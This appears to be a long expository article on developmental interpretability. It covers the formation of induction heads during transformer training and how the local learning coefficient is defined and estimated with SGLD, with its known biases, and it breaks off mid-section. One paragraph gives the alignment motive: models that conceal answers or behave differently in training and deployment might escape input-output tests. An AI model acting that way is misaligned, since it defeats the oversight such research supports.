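# Developmental interpretability and stagewise reorganization in transformer training

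## Induction heads and the idea of following a model through training

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. It is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the parts of a network do. Most interpretability researchers look for the mechanism behind some behaviour in a finished model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that such work usually covers one model, often one saved copy of it, so nobody knows whether the mechanism existed earlier in training or would appear again if training were rerun. Developmental interpretability instead compares many copies saved during the same training run. Its standard example is a pair of components that together continue repeated text.

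### Transformers, checkpoints and findings

The language models discussed here are transformers, which take in text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words) and give, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, so it is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Training makes many small adjustments to the weights, the numbers that determine the model's computations, and each adjustment is meant to lower the average loss on a batch of text. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training.

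Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the inside of a transformer as a shared channel. Each position in the text has a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts as a representation of the token there. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

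Neurons and attention heads do the reading and writing. Neurons, which are in the MLP layers, work on the vector at a single position, while attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at every position up to it. It attends mostly to the positions whose keys match the query and copies information from them into the current position. One set of weights determines where the head attends, and a separate set determines what it copies.

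An interpretability finding describes these parts and can take several forms. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations (the numbers its parts produce on a given input) to predict a property, such as whether a noun is plural. A neuron list contains the neurons that respond most strongly to some kind of input. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name. A circuit is a set of parts and an account of how they jointly compute something. Each of these describes the weights of a particular checkpoint and may not hold a thousand training steps later.

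### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues found the circuit in two-layer models without MLP layers, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then followed it through training. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model receives as two tokens, "Durs" at position 7 and "ley" at position 8. At position 40 "Durs" turns up again. In the usual notation this is [A][B] … [A], and the sensible prediction is [B]. Two heads in different layers produce it:

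1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before. At position 8 it writes into the residual stream a record that the preceding token was "Durs".
2. In the later layer, the induction head computes a query from the "Durs" at position 40. Its keys draw on the part of the residual stream where the previous-token head wrote, so the match is at position 8, the place that "Durs" came before.
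3. The induction head copies the identity of the token at position 8 into position 40, which raises the probability of "ley" as the next token.

A one-layer model cannot do this. The attention score between two positions depends only on the vectors at those positions, and without the first step nothing at position 8 indicates which token was at position 7. The rule also works for any A and B and does not rely on memorized word pairs, so researchers can test for it on random tokens.

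In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported testing this description by replacing the heads' real attention with idealized versions in two-layer models. Exact previous-token attention avoided 99% of the increase in loss that removing the previous-token head would cause. For the induction head, a simple match-and-copy pattern avoided about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. So roughly a quarter of what the induction head's attention contributed lay outside the description, even in a very small model.

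Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on repeated random text, whatever mechanism produces it, so heads that work differently can share the label. In OpenAI's GPT-2, they saw signs of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its *position*, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

### Three scores

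Researchers follow the circuit through training by computing three numbers at each checkpoint. One is a head's previous-token score, the average attention the head gives from each position to the one before it. A head that attends only to the previous position scores 1.

The prefix-matching score picks out induction heads. The researcher feeds the model a random sequence of $n$ tokens twice over and measures how much attention goes from each token in the second copy to the token that *followed* its first occurrence. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write it, for head $h$ in layer $l$, as

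$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\alpha^{(h,l)}\left(x_i,\;x_{i-(n-1)}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention from the first token to the second. With $n=50$, token 60 repeats token 10, and the score counts attention from position 60 to position 11. (Definitions vary. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, describe attention going back to the earlier A itself, position 10 here. Taken literally, that would reward a head that finds the match and stops one token short of the answer.)

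The in-context learning score measures the behaviour of the whole model. It is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A model that makes good use of its context predicts late tokens better than early ones, so its score is negative, and a more negative score means more in-context learning. Here "in-context learning" means any improvement in prediction as the text goes on, whereas many other authors use it for few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task from a handful of examples in its prompt.

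### What the 2022 study found

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, from one-layer models up to one with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning arrived abruptly during a short window early in training. Before the window, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was under 0.15 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm). Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats in small and large models alike, and it stayed there for the rest of training. They estimated that the window ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text, or 1 to 3 billion for their small models. For a large model, this falls within the first one or two per cent of training.

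Induction heads formed in the same window, judging by their prefix-matching scores. The training loss had a bump there, the only departure from its steady flattening. Because the loss is an average over so many tokens, the bump means that predictions changed widely. Some of them got worse. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing later appearances of "Dursleys" but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had preceded "Dursley". A circuit that copies what followed the same word last time would produce this error.

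Coincidence in time is correlational evidence, and for the large models it is rather coarse, since Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 checkpoints of each. They also name a plausible common cause: during the window, the layers may start to build on one another's output, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible.

Two experiments go further. In one, the team altered the architecture so that each head's key at a position was a trainable mixture of that position's key and the previous one's:

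$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha)\right)k_{j-1}$$

With this change, every head gets the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. If induction drives the jump, one-layer models should now show it and two-layer models should show it earlier, and both happened. Induction heads are therefore sufficient to produce the jump, though larger models could still have other mechanisms for it.

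The other experiment was ablation, the removal of one head at a time from a trained model. The team ran the model once to record all its attention patterns, then ran it again with those patterns fixed and one head's output set to zero. In the small attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning turned out to depend on the induction heads. In small models with MLP layers the same test is harder to read, because a missing head can upset neurons downstream that had little to do with its job. The team ran no ablations on the large models, where the cost grows faster than model size. Their own verdicts were these:

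| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues caution that the mechanism behind a score may change even while the score stays at 0.4 nats. They were more confident that induction heads explained in-context learning during the window than at the end of training. Later work supports this caution, at least for few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran ablations in 12 language models and found that few-shot performance depends mainly on "function vector" heads, whose output encodes which task the prompt calls for. Many of those heads began as induction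 heads and changed during training, so a label that was correct at an early checkpoint would no longer describe them later.

The timing of the window depends on the training recipe. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with different batch sizes $B$ (the number of texts per update) and context lengths $C$ (the number of tokens per text), and fitted a formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads start to form:

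$$N \approx e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Predicted and observed values correlate at 0.986. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference. Doubling the context length makes induction heads form after about 35% fewer updates but about 30% more tokens. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), a more theoretical treatment, also reports a slowdown with longer contexts. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, the heads never formed.

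The formula underestimates how long the small models of 2022 took to form induction heads. Those models saw about a million tokens per update in contexts of 8,192, and the formula gives a little under 0.4 billion tokens for these settings, well short of the 1 to 3 billion that Olsson and colleagues observed. That context length lies outside the range of the fit, and the learning rate in those runs was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may explain the delay. Language models therefore do not acquire induction heads at a fixed token count.

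### The 2023 agenda

In July 2023, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues proposed a research programme in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, with two main models: the induction-head study and a study of how small networks pack many features into few dimensions. They compared the programme to developmental biology, which explains an adult organism through the key steps of its growth from an embryo. In a network, these steps would be phase transitions, which are sudden shifts from one kind of internal configuration to another. The mathematics would come from singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning founded by Sumio Watanabe. It covers models, including neural networks, in which many different weight settings give the same behaviour.

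The motive for the 2023 agenda was alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Tests of inputs and outputs may miss a model that works out an answer and then conceals it, or one that can tell training from deployment. The agenda's goal was to detect when a structural change happens in training, trace it to a subset of the weights, and relate it to existing structures. Safety evaluators would then know when and where to look. In the best case, developers could intervene before a dangerous capability formed, or stop the training run.

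John Wentworth, commenting on the post, thought it undersold the idea. He argued that when a model changes slowly, observers can extrapolate and have time to react, so safety researchers most need to catch sudden changes. In a later review, Vanessa Kosoy was less sure that phase transitions should be the central focus, and would have focused instead on the theory's potential to explain why networks generalize at all.

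Hoogland and colleagues listed ways in which the programme could fail. Induction heads might be an exception, with almost everything else in a network forming gradually. Transitions might instead be so frequent that no one could sort the important ones from the rest, or so large that each would force researchers to reinterpret the whole model. Even if structures formed in clean steps, identifying them might not be enough to understand the finished network. Hoogland and colleagues also conceded that singular learning theory describes how a Bayesian learner shifts between solutions as data accumulate, whereas a training run is a single path through the space of weights, and physics has no notion of a phase transition for a single particle. The correspondence between the two kinds of transition was a conjecture.

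The term "developmental interpretability" now has two senses. Many researchers use it for any interpretability method applied across checkpoints. That practice needs no special theory and is older than the name; Naomi Saphra had already urged colleagues to repeat their analyses at intermediate checkpoints. The people who coined the term reserve it for a narrower approach, which treats the training run as if it were an idealized Bayesian learner, uses singular learning theory to derive predictions and measuring instruments for that learner, and then applies both to the real run. The best known of these instruments is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how far the weights near a solution can vary without changing the loss. The 2022 study of induction heads is developmental only in the broad sense.

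### Three claims to keep apart

Induction heads can seem to establish several things at once, and the evidence for each is quite different.

One claim is that training has discrete stages with recognizable ends. The induction-head window reported in 2022 is good evidence for one abrupt episode. In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues went further and divided all of the training of two small transformers into stages, placing a boundary wherever the curve of the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) levelled off. They do not claim that other models pass through the same stages, and they left it to future work to show that changes in the LLC and changes in structure are causally connected.

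Another claim is that stage boundaries mark reorganization, a change in which internal parts carry out a function or in how they do it. The existence of stages does not imply this, because a model could gain an ability by adding new parts without changing the old ones. Parts can also rearrange at a different time from any change visible from outside. In the small language model of the 2024 study, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to connect to each other one stage before their attention patterns showed it.

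The strongest claim is that interpretability findings such as probes, neuron lists, features and circuits no longer hold after one of these boundaries. Yet even a real reorganization might not affect a probe for an unrelated property, and a finding might also stop holding between boundaries. To test the claim, a researcher would have to measure how well a finding from before a boundary holds after it, and compare that with how well it holds over an equally long interval without one. Olsson and colleagues scored every head anew at each checkpoint, which shows the circuit forming but not whether something found in the same model at half a billion tokens would still have held later.

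## What the local learning coefficient measures and how it is estimated

To interpret a plateau in the LLC curve, we need to know what the LLC measures and how accurately it can be estimated. The LLC has an exact definition, but researchers estimate it by random sampling, with several settings to choose. In cases where the true value is known, the estimates range from nearly right to about a quarter of the true value.

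### The volume of low-loss weights

Watanabe's original learning coefficient describes a whole class of models. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to a single set of trained weights. Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the loss, a setting of the weights that no small change improves. (The loss here is the average over the whole data distribution, which a training set only approximates.) Pick a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, take all the settings near $w^*$ whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than $\varepsilon$, and call their volume $V(\varepsilon)$. As the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the volume follows the law

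$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity, and $c$ is a constant. When $m=1$, halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so it takes $\lambda$ more bits to specify the weights. A solution with a low LLC is degenerate, and simple, in the sense that many nearby settings do almost as well, so the volume shrinks slowly.

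For small loss functions the exponent is easy to work out by hand:

| Loss near the minimum | Low-loss region | LLC | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| $w^4$ | interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 1 |
| no dependence on $w$ | the whole neighbourhood | 0 | 1 |
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 | 1 |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | cross of area $4\varepsilon^{1/2}\left(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)$ | 1/2 | 2 |

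If the tolerance falls by a factor of 10,000, the interval for $w^2$ becomes 100 times shorter and the one for $w^4$ only 10 times shorter. Contributions from independent directions add, so a loss of $w_1^2+w_2^4$ with a third weight that has no effect has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 0 = 3/4. A model with $d$ weights whose loss is quadratic in every direction has an LLC of $d/2$, the maximum for any model with $d$ weights.

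In the last row of the table, the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ is zero along both axes, so its low-loss region is a cross whose arms get thinner as the tolerance falls. The table gives the area of this region within the square from −1 to 1. For small tolerances, the logarithm in the area formula outgrows the 1 beside it, which is why the multiplicity is 2.

For any product of powers $w_1^{k_1}\cdots w_d^{k_d}$, the LLC is the smallest of the fractions $1/k_i$, and the multiplicity is the number of weights that tie for it. Other losses must first be rewritten in new coordinates that turn them into such a product. The change of coordinates scales volume by another product of powers, with exponents $h_i$, and the LLC becomes the smallest $(h_i+1)/k_i$. Kurumadani (2026) sets out the full rule in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*. For example, setting $w_1=u$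 and $w_2=uv$ turns $w_1^2+w_2^2$ into $u^2(1+v^2)$ and scales area by a factor of $u$, so the LLC is $(1+1)/2=1$, as in the table. A theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that suitable coordinates always exist, but finding them for a realistic network is infeasible.

Exact values do exist for some special networks. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, treat networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Doubling all the weights into such a neuron and quartering all the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, so each neuron has one direction that costs nothing. With $d$ inputs, $p$ outputs and $K$ neurons, the LLC at a typical solution is accordingly $K(d+p-1)/2$, where a count of the weights would give $K(d+p)/2$. (The formula stops applying once there are so many neurons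 that extra ones add no new functions.)

### What second derivatives miss

Long before the LLC, researchers measured the flatness of minima, mostly with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian cannot distinguish a quartic direction, which adds 1/4 to the LLC, from a flat one, which adds nothing. The second derivative of $w^4$ is $12w^2$, which is zero at the minimum, just as it is for a weight that has no effect on the loss. At the centre of the cross, where the loss is $w_1^2w_2^2$, every second derivative is zero, as it would be on a flat plane. Summaries of the Hessian, such as its trace or largest eigenvalue, describe only the steep directions.

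The LLC ignores curvature. The low-loss interval for $100w^2$ is ten times shorter than the one for $w^2$ at every tolerance, but both shrink at the same rate, so the difference affects only the constant $c$. This is an advantage because rescaling the weights changes the curvature of a minimum without changing what the network does. Lau and colleagues proved that the LLC stays the same under any smooth and reversible change of coordinates. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (the journal version of their 2024 study), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Hessian statistics did not reveal the clear stage boundaries of the LLC curve in one of their two models.

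### From a volume to an average loss

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so the estimator uses an average instead. The excess loss $K$ of a setting is the amount by which its loss exceeds that of $w^*$. If one draws settings at random from the neighbourhood with probability proportional to $e^{-tK}$, low losses are favoured. By the volume law (with $m=1$), the amount of space at excess loss $K$ is proportional to $K^{\lambda-1}$, so the excess loss of a random draw has a density proportional to $K^{\lambda-1}e^{-tK}$. This is a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/t$, so multiplying the average excess loss by $t$ gives the LLC. For $K=w^2$, the draws are Gaussian with variance $1/(2t)$, and $t$ times the average of $w^2$ is indeed 1/2.

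In practice $t$ is $n\beta$, where $n$ is the number of data points and $\beta$ is a setting called the inverse temperature. The estimator of Lau and colleagues is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\left[L_n(w)\right]-L_n(w^*)\right)$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on the training sample and the average runs over weights with the density

$$p(w)\propto\exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}$$

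This density is the localized posterior. Its last term makes weights far from $w^*$ improbable. The recommended choice, $\beta=1/\log n$, comes from Watanabe's formula for the free energy, which a Bayesian learner uses to compare regions of weights. He proved that with this choice the estimate approaches the true value as $n$ grows, provided that the neighbourhood has a sharp boundary. The Gaussian term used in practice has no such boundary, so the theorem does not cover the practical estimator.

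### Sampling with noisy gradient descent

Lau and colleagues draw the weights using stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a form of gradient descent with deliberately added noise.

1. Compute the loss at the checkpoint, $L_n(w^*)$, and start a chain there.
2. Draw a small batch of training examples, and compute its loss and gradient at the chain's current weights. Record the loss.
3. Move the weights a little downhill, a little back towards $w^*$, and a little in a random direction:

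$$w \leftarrow w-\frac{\eta}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w)+\gamma(w-w^*)\right]+\sqrt{\eta}\,\xi$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually some hundreds or thousands of times. Discard the first part of the chain, average the recorded losses over the rest, subtract $L_n(w^*)$ and multiply by $n\beta$.
5. Run several chains with fresh noise and average their results.

Here $\xi$ is a vector of standard normal noise and $\eta$ is the step size. Each step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step.

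The estimate depends on every sampler setting. A larger $\beta$ keeps the chain nearer the bottom of the basin, where the volume law is more accurate, but the excess loss there is tiny and any error in it is multiplied by $n\beta$. The tether strength $\gamma$ has to be a compromise, because the chain should cover the whole volume of the minimum without reaching neighbouring minima (*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, 2025). The step size biases the result because the chain moves in jumps, while the theory assumes continuous motion. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) calculates that for the loss $w^2$, where the true value is 0.5, one step size gives 0.526 in the long run and doubling it gives 0.556. Finally, the chain starts at $w^*$, where the excess loss is zero, so stopping it too early gives too low an estimate.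 In a direction of curvature $h$, the influence of the starting point takes on the order of $2/\left(\eta(n\beta h+\gamma)\right)$ steps to fade, which can be very long when the curvature is low.

Researchers mostly tune these settings by looking at the recorded losses. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the usual tests. Researchers reject settings if the losses spike, fail to level off or stay correlated for long, or if independent chains level off at different values. They aim to find one group of settings that works at every checkpoint. The paper leaves the question of how robust this procedure is to future work. The right values vary a lot from case to case. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists five experiments whose step sizes differ by a factor of up to 300.

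### A chain that settles on the wrong answer

A chain can pass all of those tests and still be off by half. Take a single direction with loss $\tfrac12hw^2$, so that $h$ is its curvature, and set $w^*=0$. The localized posterior is then Gaussian with variance $1/(n\beta h+\gamma)$. The average excess loss is $h/2$ times that variance, and the estimate comes to

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n\beta h}{2\left(n\beta h+\gamma\right)}$$

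The true value for a quadratic direction is 1/2, whatever its curvature. The formula gives 0.45 if $n\beta h$ is nine times $\gamma$, which is tolerable, but 1/4 if the two are equal and 0.05 if $n\beta h$ is a ninth of $\gamma$. More sampling doesn't correct this error, because the tether changes the distribution being sampled. An untethered quartic direction also gives 1/4, so a quadratic direction with low curvature and a strong tether can be mistaken for a more degenerate one.

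Over a whole network, the estimate is more like a weighted count of the directions steeper than about $\gamma/(n\beta)$, so it brings back some of the dependence on curvature that the definition had removed. When Cullen and colleagues checked their closed-form values, their estimates depended log-linearly on $\gamma$. This made exact comparison with the theory difficult, so they advise holding the settings constant.

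### Networks with known values

There is no proof that SGLD converges on losses like these. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, explain that the existing proofs do not apply because they assume, roughly, that gradients grow at most linearly with distance. In a network of $N$ linear layers trained on squared error, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than that. An earlier theorem shows that the basic Langevin algorithm then diverges, even with exact gradients. Yet short chains near a minimum often give good estimates. Nobody has explained why, so the method has to be justified by testing it.

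The best test bed so far is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinearity between them. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but many combinations of matrices have the same product, so its minima are highly degenerate. Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for its learning coefficient in 2024. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched the formula in networks of up to 100 million weights, including at minima reached by ordinary training. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that Aoyagi's formula gives the *lowest* LLC among all of a network's optimal settings, but Lau and colleagues generated their settings at random, so the formula was only a lower bound for the values they were estimating.

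Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed weight settings whose local learning coefficient (LLC) they could calculate exactly. Some were the most degenerate optimal settings, in networks of roughly 100,000 to 100 million weights. The others were more typical and less degenerate, in networks of up to about 10,000 weights, because the exact calculation for these becomes infeasible in larger networks. They ran five samplers from these settings over a range of step sizes, with one chain per estimate.

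Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but someone measuring a real model has no true value with which to find that step size. With plain SGLD, a sizeable share of the chains also diverged at the step sizes that gave the right average. Two adaptive variants did better over a wider range of step sizes and with less scatter. One of them, RMSProp-SGLD, scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients. Its failures are also easier to notice, because when its step size is too large, the losses spike and the estimates rise far above the ceiling of $d/2$, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong estimate. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also found RMSProp-SGLD better than plain SGLD when it used the known learning coefficients of deep linear networks to narrow down its sampler settings.

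A second source of true values appeared in August 2026. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give an algorithm that finds suitable coordinates for any polynomial in two variables in a bounded number of steps. They applied it to small polynomial networks that have only two free parameters and use the same weight matrix in every layer, and set the results beside SGLD estimates. With neurons that square their input, they obtained:

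| Layers | Exact LLC | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

The SGLD estimates were too low in every case that finished, including those with other activation functions. For the networks in the table, the exact method took between 0.05 seconds and four minutes, while SGLD took seven to ten minutes on different hardware. On the largest networks with cubic or quartic neurons, the exact method did not finish within an hour, and SGLD also failed.

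This is a harsh test, since Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same settings throughout ($\gamma=1$, a step size of $10^{-5}$ and five chains of 10,000 steps). If the chains followed the update above, the noise alone would move a weight only about 0.3 from its starting value, while the tether would allow about 1. Chains that were too short may well explain part of the shortfall. But a researcher with a large network and no exact answer to compare with could easily choose the same settings.

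### Checkpoints on a slope

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and most checkpoints are not at one because training hasn't finished. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) therefore treats the estimator as an approximation to the true LLC only near a local minimum. The formula can still be computed at any checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues use it throughout training and report that the estimates are stable if the tether is strong enough. They also cite an earlier toy-model study in which the estimator worked on checkpoints taken before training finished.

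Cai works out what happens on a slope. Let the loss near a checkpoint be a tilted plane with gradient $g$ and no curvature at all. The chain slides downhill until the tether holds it, the average loss falls below the loss at the checkpoint, and the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=-\frac{(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma}$$

An LLC cannot be negative, so a negative estimate shows that the checkpoint was not a minimum on the scale of the tether. The error from a smaller slope is harder to notice because it lowers the estimate without making it negative. Doubling $\gamma$ halves this error, which fits what Hoogland and colleagues found, but it worsens another bias by further shrinking the contribution of quadratic directions with low curvature.

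Cai trained five small networks to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and estimated the LLC after every epoch (one pass through the training data). The standard estimate averaged −3,161 after the first epoch and became positive only between the eighth and ninth epochs.

The LLC can also be estimated from the variance of the sampled losses instead of their average, which avoids comparing them with the loss at the checkpoint. The gamma distribution that gives an average excess loss of $\lambda/t$ has a variance of $\lambda/t^2$, so multiplying the variance by $t^2$ gives an estimate of the LLC. Toru Imai proposed this in 2019. It does not solve the problem of slopes, where it has an error of the same size as the standard estimator's, but positive. Mini-batches are also a problem, because the random noise in their losses largely cancels in an average but adds to the variance.

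In June 2026, Cai introduced a method that measures that noise and subtracts it. At each point the chain visits, the method evaluates the loss on several independent batches. Because the point is fixed, any disagreement between the batches is noise. Cai tested the correction on the losses $u^2$ and $u^2v^2$, whose true LLC is 1/2, with artificial noise that should inflate the variance estimate by 6.25. The uncorrected estimates were 6.83 and 6.68, and the corrected ones were 0.58 and 0.43. Much of the remaining error comes from the finite temperature and step size. For $u^2v^2$, even a perfect sampler at those settings would give 0.42, because the effect of the logarithm in its volume law fades slowly. Subtracting evaluation noise does not correct errors in where the chain goes, and Cai does not claim that it does.

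Instead of the LLC, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume of the region of weight space in which a network's outputs stay close to their original values. This volume is meaningful at any checkpoint, and estimating it requires no tether to hold samples near the checkpoint. The paper reports that a small number of samples is enough, whereas SGLD needs many passes through the data to settle. However, the method measures the volume at only one tolerance, so it does not show how the volume scales as the tolerance changes.

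### Large language models

The networks with known LLC values are either linear or tiny. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) looked for an independent check for large transformers, using compression. If many weight settings near $w^*$ have almost the same loss, storing the weights less precisely should not increase the loss much. They predict that, for a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$, each weight requires about $(\lambda/d)\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, so the number of bits rises in proportion to the LLC.

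They tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, using models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they rounded every weight to a grid and looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats. Over a long stretch of training, the number of grid intervals rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit).

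The agreement is evidence that the estimates respond to something in the model, but it is weaker evidence than an $R^2$ of 0.98 suggests. Both quantities rise during training, and any two rising quantities will correlate, whatever makes them rise. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the grid size against the training step gives a similar picture. The fits also leave out some checkpoints, and they are linear in the number of intervals, whereas the formula is linear in its logarithm. Other kinds of compression gave mixed results. Replacing weight matrices with smaller factors mostly agreed with the LLC, though the relation flattened late in the training of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The curves from removing attention heads were too irregular to compare.

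A single estimate for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a data-centre GPU, with four chains of only 100 steps. At that rate, a curve with 50 checkpoints would occupy one such GPU for about a week. The model is far larger than the language model that Hoogland and colleagues divided into stages, which has about 3 million parameters, but reaching that scale depended partly on keeping the chains short.

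### Absolute values and the shape of a curve

The estimates for Pythia cannot be taken literally. They are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values among the method's unsolved problems. They used $\gamma=300$ and $n\beta=30$ after finding the theoretically preferred $\beta$ too small for stable sampling. According to the formula for quadratic directions, these settings halve the contribution of any direction with a curvature of 10 and nearly eliminate the contribution of directions with much lower curvature, which are probably the great majority in a network of this size. Changing $\beta$ also changes the estimates, although in theory it should not.

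Most users of the LLC therefore compare estimates made with the same settings and ignore their absolute size. Lau and colleagues did this with ResNet18, an image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower LLC estimates and better test accuracy, as one would expect of a measure of complexity. Training loss could not be used to distinguish most of the runs because it had fallen to zero.

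Comparing two estimates is safe if both have the same bias. The exact values from 2026 allow a rough check of this. Among networks with the same activation function, the SGLD estimates ranked every pair correctly but exaggerated the differences. From one layer to five, the true LLC falls by a factor of 31 and the estimate by a factor of more than 100. Among pairs with different activation functions, three were ranked incorrectly. In one pair, the exact values are 0.188 and 0.150, but the estimates are 0.081 and 0.093.

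The bias in these estimates may change as the model trains, which would distort a curve of the coefficient over training. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark, plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones, while the adaptive samplers overestimated at typical minima. If training moves from less to more degenerate weights, part of the resulting drop in the curve could therefore come from the sampler. The adaptive samplers preserved the order of the true values better than the others, and over a wider range of step sizes, which is a good reason to prefer them for tracking the coefficient over training.

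The choice of estimator can greatly affect the results, as in Cai's digit classifiers. Each figure below is an average over the same five networks and sampled chains.

| Epoch | Standard estimate | Relative to the lowest loss on the chain | Variance | Variance, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 559 | 228 |

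The standard estimate rises between these checkpoints, while the next two columns fall. Only the last column falls and then rises, with a minimum between epochs 37 and 49 in each of the five networks. Batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40, and its later decline hid the upturn. Placing stage boundaries at turning points would therefore give one boundary in the last column and none in the others. The late rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and tether strength, but it disappeared when Cai removed the variation that a simple slope would explain. Cai therefore treats the curve as a diagnostic that depends on the tether and does not claim that it follows the true LLC.

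These networks are close to a worst case because they are small, far from any minimum in their early epochs, and sampled with localization weak enough to produce large negative estimates. Hoogland and colleagues used stronger localization and had stable estimates. Still, a plateau in an LLC curve is more trustworthy if it stays at the same training step when the researcher changes $\gamma$, $\beta$ and the step size, or switches to another sampler. Hoogland and colleagues also repeated the training run with a new random seed and found similar stage divisions. This makes it unlikely that the stages were an accident of one run, but it cannot reveal a bias that the same sampler settings would reproduce every time.

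## Why singular learning theory expects training to proceed in stages

Placing stage boundaries at plateaus of the LLC curve makes sense only if a learner tends to settle on one kind of solution before moving to another. Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect this of a Bayesian learner. This learner starts with a prior, a probability density over all possible weights, and updates it to a posterior by reweighting each setting of the weights by how probable it makes the data. As data accumulate, the posterior can shift suddenly from one region of weight space to another.

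### The free energy formula

Take a region $W$ of weight space around a local minimum $w^*$. Its free energy after $n$ examples is

$$F_n(W)=-\log\int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

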